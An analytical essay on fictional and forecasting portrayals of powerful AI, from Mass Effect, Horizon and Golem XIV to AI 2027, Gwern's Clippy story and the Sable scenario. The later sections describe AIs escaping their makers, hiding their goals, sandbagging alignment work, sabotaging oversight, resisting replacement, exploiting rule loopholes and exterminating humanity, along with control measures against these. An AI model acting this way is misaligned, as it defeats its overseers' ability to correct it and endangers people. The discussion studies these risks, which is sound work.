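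The Catalyst still follows its instruction. By its own standard, a harvested species is safe because its genetic material survives inside a Reaper. The Leviathans presumably wanted species to go on living as species, but they asked for preservation, and stored genetic material can outlast a living species.

The Catalyst's claim that war is inevitable is weaker than it looks, because the Catalyst acts before each predicted disaster and never finds out whether it would have happened. Even if harvests have come every 50,000 years for a billion years, or about 20,000 times, most of its evidence comes from before the first one. The later civilizations also aren't independent cases, because the Reapers steer them all towards the same technology.

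At the end of the third game the player's character, Commander Shepard, reaches the Catalyst with a device, the Crucible, that can end the cycle. The Catalyst offers up to three ways to use it, depending on how well the player has prepared:

- Shepard can destroy the Reapers, along with all other artificial intelligence, including machines that have become allies.
- Shepard can die and take the Catalyst's place, controlling the Reapers.
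- Shepard can die and merge organic and synthetic life throughout the galaxy, so that the two sides no longer exist.

Each choice accepts a good deal of the Catalyst's reasoning. Destruction sacrifices the machines to save the living, control keeps the Reapers but changes their commander, and merging removes the difference that the Catalyst blames for the wars. When the ending appeared in March 2012, many players complained that it left plot holes and made their earlier decisions irrelevant. In June BioWare released an extended version that let Shepard reject all three options, but the Reapers then win and the harvest goes ahead.

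The instruction that explains the Reapers came late in the writing too. The harvest follows from it in the story, but the writers had the harvest first and then looked for a reason. Drew Karpyshyn, the lead writer of the first two games, says the team modelled the Reapers on H. P. Lovecraft's ancient gods, whose purposes people can't hope to understand. The writers also considered a different motive, in which the Reapers were trying to stop civilizations from using a form of energy that would hasten the end of the universe. *Leviathan* came out in August 2012, five months after the ending it helps to explain.

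### Malice, literal obedience and indifference

In 2015, the physicist Stephen Hawking objected to the usual picture of hostile machines. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he said, meaning competence in pursuit of the wrong goal. He compared people to ants whose nest lies in the way of an engineer who has nothing against them but wants to flood their valley for a hydroelectric dam.

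In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, Eden (2016) makes a similar complaint about *Terminator* and *The Matrix*. Eden says that nearly all serious writers on superintelligence reject the idea of a robot uprising because it assumes that human emotions will appear in a machine. They warn instead about a machine's indifference to people. People keep pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon, not to enslave them, and hunters wiped out the sea mink without meaning to. Eden's main example is Bostrom's paperclip factory, a thought experiment with the same premise as *Universal Paperclips*.

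This is a good objection to Ellison's story. It's less clear how far it applies to Skynet, which attacks only after its operators try to shut it down, although self-defence doesn't seem to explain why it hunts the survivors for decades. The objection doesn't work against science fiction in general, because Jones had already written a novel about competence without malice almost fifty years before Hawking spoke. The machine in it, Colossus, bears nobody any ill will and is just better at preventing war than anyone expected.

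*Colossus* also improves on Hawking's version by giving the machine a goal that nearly everyone shares, which is to prevent war. Making paperclips is obviously a foolish goal for a superintelligence, but a committee checking Colossus's goal before activation would have approved it, because the fault lies in what the goal leaves out, which is much harder to notice. Eden also describes this case, as a subtler form of indifference in which a well-meaning AI might ignore values such as freedom and autonomy and conclude that it is best to keep everyone on hallucinogenic drugs.

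Still, a machine that is indifferent to people's freedom differs from one that is indifferent to people altogether. The first machine has instructions about people, so it can't leave them alone.

| Machine | What its makers told it to do | How it reads this | Result | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus | Prevent war | People start wars, so it must govern them | Peace under a dictatorship | Literal obedience |
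| Williamson's humanoids | Serve people and guard them from harm | Almost any activity is a risk | Safe people with nothing to do | Literal obedience |
| The Catalyst | Preserve organic life at any cost | Genetic material inside a Reaper counts as preserved | A harvest every 50,000 years | Literal obedience |
| The AI in *Universal Paperclips* | Make paperclips | Everything is raw material | No Earth | Indifference |
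| AM | Run a world war | It has a grudge instead of a reading | Five prisoners, then one | Malice |

One way to tell these causes apart is to ask what the machine would do if everyone left for a distant planet. AM would want its victims back, since it has no other use for its powers. The paperclip maker wouldn't care that they had gone, but it would eventually turn their new planet into paperclips too. The humanoids would follow to look after them. Colossus would probably follow as well, because people can start a war anywhere. In BioWare's *Mass Effect: Andromeda* (2017), an expedition travels to another galaxy with the secret purpose of saving some people from the Reapers. The Reapers don't appear in that game, but this may only mean that they are occupied in the Milky Way.

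Literal obedience can be harder to escape than indifference. People might survive an indifferent machine for a while by staying out of its way, and they might even bargain with it if they had something it needed, but neither would help with a machine whose whole purpose concerns them. On the other hand, an obedient machine has some reason to keep people alive, and its makers might have prevented the trouble with a better instruction, though no wording would have helped with AM.

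In Brown's "Answer," the engineers ask their machine a question but give it no purpose, so its only known goal is to keep the switch closed. The story therefore fits none of these descriptions.

### Do people submit?

Hipple thinks these stories are more about the people who meet the machines than about the machines themselves. He borrows the word *numinous* from the theologian Rudolf Otto, who used it for the awe people feel before something overpowering and wholly unlike themselves. Hipple argues that "human groups tend to submit to overwhelming power", whether or not it is divine, and that they could come to treat a superintelligent machine as a god.

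Many of Hipple's examples come from the original *Star Trek* television series (1966–1969). In "The Return of the Archons", a computer rules a docile society in the name of Landru, a long-dead leader. In "The Apple", villagers serve Vaal, a machine that controls their weather and keeps them from ageing. Neither population rebels, and an outsider, Captain Kirk, has to free them. He also has some evidence about real people from ELIZA, a simple program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, which turned users' statements back into questions. Some users asked to talk to it in private and insisted that it understood them, even after Weizenbaum had explained how it worked. This is good evidence that people readily see a mind in a machine, but not that they would submit to a machine with power over them, because ELIZA had none.

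Hipple treats the film of *Colossus* as the grittier version of the same idea. When the director of the CIA calls the machine "he", the President tells him not to personalise it, since "the next stop is deification". As Colossus gains power, the action moves from warm rooms above ground to a pale chamber below, which Hipple calls a chapel. He finds the prediction that people will love Colossus "alarmingly believable" and Forbin's last "Never!" hollow.

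Fear is enough to explain why the characters obey Colossus, although the imagery suggests that the filmmakers had religion in mind. The characters cut the link, fake a love affair, sabotage the missiles and try to crash the computer, and they obey only when they think that disobedience will destroy a city. The film shows nobody who could safely disobey Colossus and chooses not to, so we can't tell whether awe also plays a part. Colossus itself expects people to defend it out of "self-interest" at first and to love it later.

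Jones's sequels, which Hipple doesn't discuss, are better evidence for his view. By the second novel much of humanity worships Colossus, and Forbin, who swore he would never love it, runs its staff. But the same novel has an active resistance, and Blake is not submissive. Forbin does his job without reverence and turns on the machine when it takes his wife. People have lived under human dictators in more or less the same way.

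The Sect's faith is also hard to interpret. Its members have had five years without war or poverty, so some may simply be grateful. Others may pray because they fear the secret police. Still others may have benefited from belonging, since the Sect can arrest people and one of its founders was an administrator.

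## Endings in which the machine restores the world or leaves it

Colossus ends war but never gives up its power. A few writers have imagined equally capable machines that treat people better, or at least leave them alone. The last computer in "The Last Question" restarts the universe, and Campbell's Machine leaves two species because it thinks they need to manage without it. The *Horizon* games, Neal Shusterman's *The Toll* and Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV* show more fully how such an ending could come about and what would be lost.

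### GAIA and her nine functions

*Horizon Zero Dawn* takes place in the thirty-first century, among tribes who hunt animal-like machines for their parts. Aloy, a young outcast, learns how the world became this way. In the 2060s Ted Faro's company made war robots that could copy themselves and eat living matter for fuel, and one swarm stopped obeying orders. According to Horizon Wiki, a fan-written encyclopedia, the roboticist Elisabet Sobeck calculated that the swarm would destroy all life within fifteen months. Rather than try to prevent this, Sobeck's project, Zero Dawn, built an AI called GAIA that would work out the robots' shutdown codes after everyone was dead and then bring life back.

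Humans did much of the work in advance by writing GAIA and nine specialised programs, her subordinate functions, and freezing the embryos from which new people would grow. GAIA and the functions did the rest without supervision. PlayStation's plot summary, *Horizon Zero Dawn*, credits GAIA with developing the machines that Aloy hunts. HEPHAESTUS manufactured them in underground factories, and MINERVA built the towers that broadcast the codes.

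In the sequel, *Horizon Forbidden West* (2022), GAIA gives Aloy a list of the functions with a "heuristic processing density" for each. Horizon Wiki's *The Subordinate Functions* transcribes the list. The game doesn't define the term, but the nine figures add up to 98.4 per cent, so they are probably shares of the whole system.

| Function | Its task | Density | What it does once it is independent |
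|---|---|---|---|
| HEPHAESTUS | Design and make the machines | 39.4% | Makes machines that hunt people |
| MINERVA | Find and broadcast the shutdown codes | 17.2% | Rejoins GAIA |
| DEMETER | Restore soil and plants | 8.3% | Apparently makes metal flowers containing poems, then rejoins GAIA |
| POSEIDON | Clean the water | 7.7% | Hides, then rejoins GAIA |
| ARTEMIS | Bring back animals | 7.4% | Rejoins GAIA |
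| AETHER | Clean the air | 6.8% | Hides, then rejoins GAIA |
| APOLLO | Teach the new humans | 4.8% | Rejoins GAIA |
| ELEUTHIA | Grow humans from embryos | 3.6% | Rejoins GAIA |
| HADES | Destroy failed biospheres | 3.2% | Tries to destroy the successful one |

GAIA shut down the swarm in about 2116, according to Horizon Wiki. Another article on the site says the shutdown took hundreds of years, which doesn't fit the site's date of 2154 for the end of her first attempt at a new biosphere. The first three attempts failed. The fourth worked, and ELEUTHIA raised a new generation of people.

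GAIA is an unusual example of an AI that creates other AIs. She dominates the other programs and acts without human approval, but only because nobody is alive to give it, and her makers approved the plan before they died. People wrote the functions as parts of her, and a hostile signal, rather than GAIA, later gave them independent minds.

### The purpose of HADES

Sobeck had a good reason for including HADES. She expected GAIA to get the biosphere wrong at first, and a half-working biosphere might be a worse starting point than a dead planet. If that happened, HADES would take control from GAIA, destroy what she had made and give control back so that she could try again. Horizon Wiki's *HADES* says this happened in 2154, 2161 and 2168.

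A reset makes a large difference to the odds. Suppose that each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of working and that the attempts are independent. A single attempt will probably fail, but the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is

1 − 0.7ⁿ,

which is about 76 per cent for four attempts and 97 per cent for ten.

Sobeck presumably wanted a separate program to do the destroying because GAIA, who could in principle have done it herself, might have waited too long to give up on a failing world. Sobeck had encouraged GAIA's capacity for empathy so that she would grieve for the life that was lost and want to protect what replaced it.

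Travis Tate, a former criminal hacker, had to work out how HADES would overrule GAIA. Horizon Wiki's *HADES Protocol* transcribes a log in which he complains that all his earlier methods were too hard or too soft. The hard ones made GAIA give up control but damaged her core, so she couldn't take over again. Tate's team had HADES practise on copies of GAIA in a laboratory sealed against every signal.

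Tate's solution had a weakness that practice couldn't fix. HADES was meant to take control from GAIA only when a biosphere had failed, but it was able to do so at any time. In August 3020, a signal arrived from the Sirius star system. Nemesis, an AI formed from the stored minds of human colonists there, had sent it to deny its makers a refuge on Earth. Nemesis meant to wake only HADES, but all nine functions became minds of their own. HADES had the smallest share of the system's processing, yet GAIA couldn't fend it off.

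GAIA blew up her own reactor to stop HADES. Before that, she ordered ELEUTHIA to grow a clone of Sobeck, Aloy, whose genes would unlock a master override that could destroy HADES. HADES meanwhile released a virus that freed all the functions, and escaped. It posed as a god to the losing side of a civil war, raised an army, and tried to use one of MINERVA's towers to wake Faro's robots. Aloy reached the tower and stabbed HADES with a spear that carried the override.

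With hindsight, GAIA should have got rid of HADES after 2168 instead of keeping it for another 852 years. But only GAIA could have decided that the biosphere was permanently safe, and HADES existed because Sobeck didn't trust her to judge that.

### What the other functions do on their own

Most of the functions do little harm when they become independent. Horizon Wiki describes the three that Aloy collects in the sequel as "lost and scared". HEPHAESTUS is the exception, and its behaviour is easier to explain than HADES's, because the signal didn't make it hate life.

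People had been hunting the machines for centuries. GAIA responded by making the machines timid, so that they would run away. After GAIA's death, HEPHAESTUS made them attack on sight, then designed new ones specifically to kill people. It did this deliberately, although the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on *Horizon Zero Dawn* suggests neglect by describing the machines as becoming feral without GAIA. HEPHAESTUS's job was to produce and maintain machines, and hunters destroyed them. GAIA had known what the machines were for, but HEPHAESTUS had only ever been responsible for one part of the plan, so it could fulfill its own purpose perfectly and still wreck the plan.

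Without GAIA the biosphere also begins to fail, with violent storms and a red blight that poisons the plants. Faro's sabotage had destroyed her backups, except for the copies in the sealed laboratory where HADES had practised. Aloy starts one of these and persuades MINERVA to merge with it. The new GAIA explains that she can't yet absorb HEPHAESTUS, because it would absorb her instead. In her list, MINERVA gives her 17.2 per cent, and the three functions within Aloy's reach, AETHER, DEMETER and POSEIDON, would add 22.8. She needs all three, because the total of 40.0 is only just above the 39.4 of HEPHAESTUS.

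GAIA's authority over HEPHAESTUS, her most useful subordinate, depends on her size, at least once HEPHAESTUS has a will of its own. HEPHAESTUS escapes at the end of the game anyway, but GAIA expects to stabilise the biosphere within a year using the other functions.

### The Thunderhead and its deleted drafts

Shusterman's trilogy, *Scythe* (2016), *Thunderhead* (2018) and *The Toll* (2019), is set in a far future without disease, poverty or natural death. An AI called the Thunderhead governs a united Earth well. To limit the population, an order of humans called scythes chooses people to kill. The Thunderhead has no authority over the scythes and may not interfere with them.

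By the end of the second book, a scythe called Goddard has killed the order's leaders by sinking the floating city they ruled from. The Thunderhead then treats everyone except a young man named Greyson Tolliver as "unsavory", its term for troublemakers, and stops talking to them. In *The Toll* a religious movement takes Greyson for a prophet, while Goddard extends his power and lets scythes kill as many people as they like.

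The Thunderhead can't remove Goddard without breaking its own rule, so it builds starships on a remote Pacific atoll to settle people on other planets. Scythes had secretly sabotaged earlier colonies because humanity wouldn't need scythes if it had room to grow. The new colonies will be too far away for the Thunderhead to look after, so it decides to create another AI to go with them.

It does this by trial and error. At intervals in the book, the Thunderhead talks to its latest draft, finds something wrong with it, and deletes it. It wants a mind that it can trust with people's lives in a place where no one will be able to correct it. The drafts are all highly intelligent, but each falls short in some way. Eventually the Thunderhead concludes that they lack the experience of being human, which it lacks too. To find out what that is like, it briefly takes over the body of a ship's captain,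 Jeri Soberanis. It doesn't ask Jeri first, and Greyson is furious. Afterwards it makes Cirrus, the draft it keeps.

Its standard is a high one, but applying it by interview is risky. Suppose that one draft in a million is really fit, and that the interview always passes a fit draft but also passes one unfit draft in 10,000. Out of a million drafts, about 100 unfit ones and one fit one would pass. The first draft to pass would then have only about a 1 per cent chance of being the right one. In general, if a fraction *f* of drafts are fit and the interview wrongly passes a fraction *e* of the others, the chance that a draft which passes is fit is

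*f*/(*f* + (1 − *f*)*e*).

When *f* is one in a million, this reaches 99 per cent only if the interview passes at most about one unfit draft in 99 million.

The Thunderhead learns from each failed draft, so *f* should rise over time. But it learns only from the faults it can see, and changing a draft until a fault no longer shows in conversation might hide the fault rather than remove it. Shusterman avoids this difficulty by having the Thunderhead, after its time in Jeri's body, change what it puts into the draft instead of only asking harder questions. It is unclear whether a short time in one borrowed body could supply what all the earlier drafts lacked.

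The deletions are harder to excuse than the novel's hopeful ending suggests. The drafts can hold a conversation about their own existence. If they have experiences, then the Thunderhead, which won't take a human life, has ended many lives of its own kind for flaws they did nothing to acquire. It can reply that an unfit guardian might kill everyone in a colony, which is a good reason not to send one but isn't obviously a reason to delete it. The Thunderhead keeps records of human memories to restore people who die in accidents, so it could presumably keep a failed draft inactive until someone finds a safe use for it. A stored draft might one day escape, and being stored forever may be no better for the draft than deletion, though the Thunderhead would never accept that second argument about a human being.

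Cirrus also lets the Thunderhead get around a law. The ships carry large numbers of people whom scythes have killed, and the Thunderhead may not revive them. Cirrus can, because it is a different AI and the law doesn't apply to it. The Thunderhead uses this loophole kindly, but any AI could use the same method to escape a rule that applies only to itself. The ships leave while Goddard's forces are attacking. On Earth, one of the older scythes sets off a fail-safe that the order's founders had hidden. It brings back deadly diseases, which kill people in place of the scythes, and the order ends.

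### The machine that stops talking

*Golem XIV* has hardly any plot. Lem published the first part in 1973 and the complete version in 1981. He presents it as a scholarly edition of a computer's lectures, with an introduction, an anonymous warning from the Pentagon and instructions for people about to meet the machine. The foreword, by a fictional scientist named Irving Creve, is dated 2027.

Creve explains that the American military spent decades building computers to plan its wars. As the machines became too complicated for people to design, earlier ones helped to design later ones. This long and very expensive line of strategists ends with Golem XIV, whose name stands in part for "ethically stabilized". Golem finds the military's requirements logically inconsistent and loses interest in them. It becomes a philosopher instead, and its makers let it lecture to scientists.

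In its first lecture, Golem tells its audience that they were not the goal of evolution. Organisms exist to pass on the genetic code, and reason is a by-product. Golem doesn't think evolution has made progress either, because it considers an alga that lives directly on sunlight better engineered than an eagle. It says people can keep their present nature, or redesign themselves in pursuit of greater intelligence and stop being human.

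Golem has been raising its own intelligence, and has paused so that people can still follow it. In the second lecture, Golem explains what it expects when it resumes. Minds can grow from one level to another, but the levels are separated by zones of silence, in which a mind can't communicate with those below. A mind can't tell before entering one whether it will come out. Another military computer, Honest Annie, is already far beyond Golem and doesn't talk to people.

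In the afterword, dated 2047, Richard Popp reports that Creve had hoped to add Golem's answers to a series of yes-or-no questions, but Golem suddenly stopped communicating. Unlike the operating systems in *Her*, it didn't say goodbye. Nobody knows why it stopped. It may have moved up a level, destroyed itself in the attempt, or had enough.

Golem creates no other minds in the book, so it fails one of the tests for a creating AI, but it belongs here because it is the product of a chain of machines designing machines. The Pentagon gave the first machine a purpose, and the last one didn't inherit it. Asimov's computers avoid this failure for ten trillion years. Here the value drift was lucky for everyone, since the alternative was a superintelligence that was good at war.

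### Why these endings aren't worse

GAIA can restore the world because Sobeck fixed her purpose in advance, by teaching as well as programming. In a conversation that TV Tropes transcribes, Sobeck passes on her mother's advice to use intelligence "to serve life, not death". Colossus also had a good, fixed purpose, so the difference may be mostly one of circumstances. Colossus had to prevent war among people who already existed and wanted other things. For the first century of her work GAIA had nobody to overrule, so a mistake about what people want could hurt no one, and HADES could erase her mistakes about nature. People came into conflict with her purpose only when they began to hunt her machines, and she responded by changing the machines.

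The Thunderhead's restraint differs from GAIA's because it has people to govern and the power to do almost anything to them, yet it keeps to limits that it could probably evade. This makes it more impressive than GAIA but less reliable, because the limits hold only as long as the Thunderhead wants them to. It crosses one when it takes Jeri's body, and nobody in the novel could have stopped it. Its motive is good, as Prime Intellect's was at every step towards the Change.

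Golem's loss of interest in people is no safeguard, since the AI in *Universal Paperclips* isn't interested in them either and it takes the Earth apart. Lem's machine is harmless because it wants to understand things and can do that inside one building. Lem once said that curiosity was the only trait Golem shared with humans. A curious machine that needed much more energy or matter for its next stage of growth would be far more dangerous, and nothing in Golem's lectures suggests that it would feel obliged to ask permission.

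### What people lose

Even where the ending is happy, people lose something that the machine can't give back. GAIA restores the human species, but everyone who lived before 2066 is still dead. The new people also lose the science and history that APOLLO should have taught them, because Faro, who didn't want anyone to know what he had done, erased its archive and murdered the scientists who might have replaced it. ELEUTHIA could give the children only a nursery education before releasing them into the wild as teenagers. Their descendants worship the door of the place where she raised the children. Faro caused this loss, but GAIA's plan was fragile enough that one man could do it.

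People in Shusterman's world have lost most of their reasons to make an effort, since the Thunderhead does everything important better than they can. When it stops speaking to them, they also lose a companion that has listened to each of them since birth. The dead on the ships are revived, but on another planet, and no one asked them whether they wanted to go.

Humans in Lem's story keep their lives and governments but stop believing that human intelligence is the highest kind. When Golem falls silent, they are left knowing that there are answers they will never be able to understand.

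### A good ruler that nobody can remove

An old objection to benevolent rule is that a slave whose master never gives a harsh order is still a slave, because the master could give one tomorrow and the slave could do nothing about it. People under a machine like the Thunderhead are in the same position, however contented they are. On this view, good treatment doesn't make up for the loss of self-government, because what matters is whether people can dismiss their ruler.

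In the *Horizon* games, GAIA doesn't rule anyone. She manages the air, water and soil, while the tribes, unaware that she exists, choose their own leaders and fight their own wars. Humans can also remove her from control with the master override. Faro suggested it in case she went wrong, and Sobeck contemptuously rejected the idea because it came from him. According to Horizon Wiki, she gave way because GAIA herself spoke up for it.

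This is a better answer than most fictional machines can offer, but it is only a partial one. The override needs Sobeck's genes, so in practice only her clones can use it, and the tribes have no say. The tribes also couldn't survive switching GAIA off, because they depend on what she does, as the storms in the sequel show. APOLLO, the part of the plan that failed, was supposed to teach them enough to look after the world themselves. That would have met the objection much more directly than the override does, by making them less dependent on her.

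*The Toll* replies that people abused the one great power they kept. The scythes are the only part of government in human hands, and also the only corrupt part. This argument is unfair because Shusterman gave people only the power to kill. We can learn little from scythes who get used to killing about how ordinary people would run schools or a water supply, and after generations under the Thunderhead nobody has had any practice at running them.

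The starships are a stronger reply, because once humanity lives on many worlds, light-years apart, no single machine can govern all of it, and one ruler's mistake can't ruin everyone. The Thunderhead is the trilogy's closest thing to a singleton, and it uses its power to make sure there won't be another. But it also decides who will watch over the colonists, by its own standard and after interviews that no human attended. The colonists may come to love Cirrus, but they didn't choose it and have no obvious way to replace it.

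Golem could presumably govern people, or at least manipulate them, but it refuses and gives lectures instead. This fully meets the objection, but people go without everything a benevolent ruler might have done for them. Golem cures no diseases, and the only wars it perhaps prevents are those it was supposed to plan.

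## Scenarios written by AI researchers and forecasters

Over the past decade, people who work on AI or try to predict it have started writing stories to argue that a particular future is possible, or even likely. Lem, by contrast, wasn't making a forecast when he dated the foreword to *Golem XIV* 2027. Some of the newer plots are close to Campbell's or Jones's, but their writers have less freedom to invent. Williams could give Prime Intellect a new law of physics, whereas a writer who wants readers to worry about the real world has to base each step on a known technique, a measured trend or a plausible human mistake.

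Four of these scenarios are especially relevant here: Tegmark's Prometheus tale, a short story by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, *AI 2027*, and the story of an AI called Sable in a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Eli Lifland, one of the five people behind *AI 2027*, explains why they wrote a scenario in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026). He says many people had said that AI might take over, but hardly anyone had worked through what that would look like. A concrete sequence lets critics say exactly where they disagree. He also thinks a scenario feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument, though a story can feel real without being likely.

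### Prometheus and Clippy

In Tegmark's tale, a secret team inside a technology company, the Omegas, builds Prometheus to be good at one job, programming AI systems. Their plan applies Good's argument. They start Prometheus on a Friday morning, and by ten o'clock it has redesigned itself once but is still worse than people at programming AI. Version 5.0, at two in the afternoon, astonishes them, and by nightfall they have version 10.0 and start using it to make money. Prometheus does online piecework, then makes films, then invents products for front companies to sell. The Omegas use the profits to buy influence over news and politics, and eventually they run the world.

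The nine redesigns take up very little of the tale, and Tegmark doesn't say what version 5.0 can do that version 1.0 couldn't. He spends far more time on how a small group could use a private lead in AI to gain power without force. Prometheus also doesn't count as a creating AI, because the Omegas approve everything it does and keep it off the internet. In a later chapter, Tegmark considers how it might escape.

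Gwern Branwen wrote *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) to describe a very fast takeoff using only kinds of neural network and effects of scale that researchers already knew about. In the story, a researcher at a large company starts an experiment called HQU and goes out drinking. The experiment is just small enough to avoid a rule requiring a month's notice and an ethics board's approval. It evolves programs that learn to do an enormous range of tasks.

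At three in the morning, HQU forms a concept of itself as an agent in a world. It then reads an old web page about Clippy, an imaginary AI that turns on its makers in order to make paperclips. HQU's own situation resembles Clippy's, so it assigns a probability of about 0.001 per cent to being Clippy. Clippy could seize the computers that set its reward and give itself as much reward as it liked. That reward is so large that even a tiny probability of being Clippy shifts HQU's choices, and each Clippy-like choice is further evidence that it is Clippy. The probability reaches 0.1 per cent and keeps rising by one unit of log odds an hour. If these are natural logarithms, it would take about seven more hours to reach 50 per cent. HQU gets there sooner because it breaks into a badly written website and counts this as evidence, since only Clippy would do that.

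Clippy copies itself out and considers hiding. But if someone has noticed the escape, one raid will destroy its only copy while it lies low, so it decides to move fast, though nobody has noticed. It steals money through a flaw in a cryptocurrency, rents computers at 50 million dollars an hour, and finds a bug that gives it control of about a billion devices. Small, specialised versions run on phones, and larger versions direct them.

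The government has a much bigger AI than Clippy, called LevAIthan, built from many parts that must communicate in language people can read. LevAIthan recognises the danger and tells its overseers to press the emergency button. They run LevAIthan again to make sure, and Clippy destroys it with hijacked drones. Within a week of escaping, Clippy has trained a successor, Clippy2, and within a month humanity is gone.

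Branwen estimates that Clippy2, which is a thousand times larger than Clippy, is "something like log(1000)", or about seven times, smarter. On this scale, another thousandfold increase in size would make it only about fourteen times smarter than Clippy. So the growth comes mostly from theft, which gives Clippy about 100,000 times HQU's computing power in a week, and Clippy can steal the world's computers only once. The story also depends on a good deal of luck, because HQU discovered itself, which was improbable for such a small program and which much larger ones hadn't done.

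Branwen does not address the question that worried Campbell, whether a new AI will want the same things as the AI that created it. Clippy trains Clippy2 from scratch instead of from its own memories, and never seems to consider the question.

### From Agent-1 to Agent-4

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* in April 2025 with Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis as a game, and took comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the whole draft and started again.

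The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American company whose Chinese rival is DeepCent. OpenBrain trains AIs to speed up AI research. A speed-up multiplier of 3 means that the company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would have made in three weeks without AI. These times include running experiments as well as thinking.

| System | When | Research multiplier | How well it shares OpenBrain's aims |
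|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Early 2026 | 1.5, later 2 | Tells researchers what they want to hear |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | 3 | Mostly aligned |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 4, rising to 10 by June | Misaligned, but not plotting |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | About 50 | Deliberately works against the company |

Better algorithms account for only about half of AI progress. The other half comes from adding computers, which AI doesn't yet speed up. If the multiplier is *m*, overall progress is therefore about

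(*m* + 1)/2

times as fast as normal. A multiplier of 10 gives 5.5, and one of 50 gives 25.5.

The multipliers are also much smaller than the size of the workforces would suggest. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which together do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working 30 times faster than normal. Yet algorithms improve only 4 times as fast, because programs still take time to run and somebody has to choose which experiments to do. This partly answers the objection to Good that thinking isn't the only scarce resource. Kokotajlo and his colleagues also expect the growth to run out. If five to ten years of ordinary research would exhaust the possible improvements, a multiplier of 100 would exhaust them in 18 to 37 days.

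*AI 2027* describes how each model helps to produce a better one. The fictional company OpenBrain gives a model more time to work on a problem, or runs many copies of it, which takes a lot of computing power but produces better answers. OpenBrain then trains a new model to reach those answers quickly, and repeats the process with that model. The technique already worked for Go, where the rules determine who has won. The story assumes that by 2027 the models have also become good at judging work that has no clear right answer.

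Another advance, which matters more for safety, is that Agent-3 reasons by passing long lists of numbers back to itself instead of writing text. This method may carry over a thousand times as much information as a word-sized piece of text, which carries about 17 bits, but people can no longer read what the model is thinking. Kokotajlo and his colleagues say that if the first AIs to automate research still think mostly in honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the future will be more hopeful than the one in their story.

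The takeoff lasts nine months. OpenBrain has an AI that can outperform any human coder in March 2027, one that can outperform any human AI researcher in August, one far beyond any human researcher in November, and a superintelligence in December. To estimate the time between milestones, the forecasters judged how long people would need to get from one to the next without AI, then adjusted for the speed-up they expected from AI. They thought the takeoff could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster.

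### The plot inside the company

Agent-4's rebellion is an unintended result of its training. OpenBrain trains it mainly to succeed at difficult tasks and only a little to be honest. Outside a narrow range of checkable questions, the training can't distinguish an honest answer from one that only looks honest. Knowledge, resources and influence help with almost any task, so Agent-4 comes to pursue them for their own sake. Lifland recalls giving this kind of goal a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent, and he thinks any specific guess about an AI's goals is unlikely to be right.

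"Agent-4" is the name of a collective of 300,000 copies. Individual copies are switched off all the time and don't mind, but the collective wants to survive, much as a company does while its employees come and go. It holds back research that would lead to its replacement and secretly sabotages the small part of alignment research that might expose it. When OpenBrain asks for a successor that follows the company's rules, Agent-4 plans to build one that serves Agent-4 instead.

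The safety team finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment tasks, which suggests that they had been putting effort into doing those tasks badly. Probes also show Agent-4 thinking about deception and takeover when it has no reason to. Either finding could have an innocent explanation, and DeepCent is only two months behind. After someone leaks the team's memo to the press, a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4.

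### The race and the slowdown

In the first ending, the committee votes six to four to continue. Agent-4 then has to solve its own alignment problem. It knows little about how an AI's goals work, and its own goals are a mix of conflicting habits, so it can't just copy them. It gives Agent-5 the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4 to grow and flourish as it wishes, and leaves the details for later.

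Agent-4's approach is cleverer than anything Campbell's or Asimov's machines do, because Agent-4 doesn't have to know exactly what it wants before it builds its successor. But Sledge also thought that "guard men from harm" left little room for misunderstanding. An Agent-5 far cleverer than Agent-4 might decide that the safest Agent-4 is one that never does anything. Many human makers in fiction are ruined by creations that obey them too literally, and the scenario doesn't explain why Agent-4 should avoid the same fate.

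Agent-5 wins over the government by being useful, and it mostly obeys the rules. In 2028 it runs a robot economy for the American military, while a Chinese AI does the same for China. The two AIs negotiate a peace in 2029 and design a joint replacement, Consensus-1, which is supposed to serve both countries but actually serves the two AIs. Consensus-1 waits until mid-2030, to be surer of success, before killing nearly everyone with biological weapons.

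In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes to slow down, and OpenBrain loses its lead over DeepCent. OpenBrain returns to an older base model and trains Safer-1, which has to reason in text. Other programs reword the text to break up any hidden messages, and on large tasks separate copies of the model make the plan, explain it and carry it out. Researchers can now see when a training method produces bad goals, so they try many methods and keep the one that works. The result, Safer-2, is aligned. Agent-4 helps to build Safer-1 even though the team suspects it, because research has become too fast for people to keep up without it. The team thinks it can keep Agent-4 under control.

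The government meanwhile gives OpenBrain most of the computers belonging to five rival companies. America and China again make a deal, but this time the American AI serves its makers' interests. People survive, but a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials controls the most powerful machine on Earth. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a later scenario by the same group, describe the two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

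### Why Sable waits

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI, is mostly direct argument, but its middle section tells the story of an AI called Sable. A company called Galvanic trains Sable, which does some of its reasoning in a form people can't read. Galvanic lets it work overnight on famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Sable realises that it wants things its makers don't, and hides this. It later gets a copy of itself out of the company and starts to earn money and recruit human helpers.

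For most of the story, Sable runs many copies of itself but doesn't design a more capable successor, because it doesn't know how to make a much smarter mind that would share its goals. Galvanic has the same alignment problem but takes it less seriously. Sable releases a disease that leaves people dependent on AI for medicine and labour, and they build the computers and robots it needs. It makes itself vastly more intelligent only near the end, once it can do so safely, and humanity dies out as a result.

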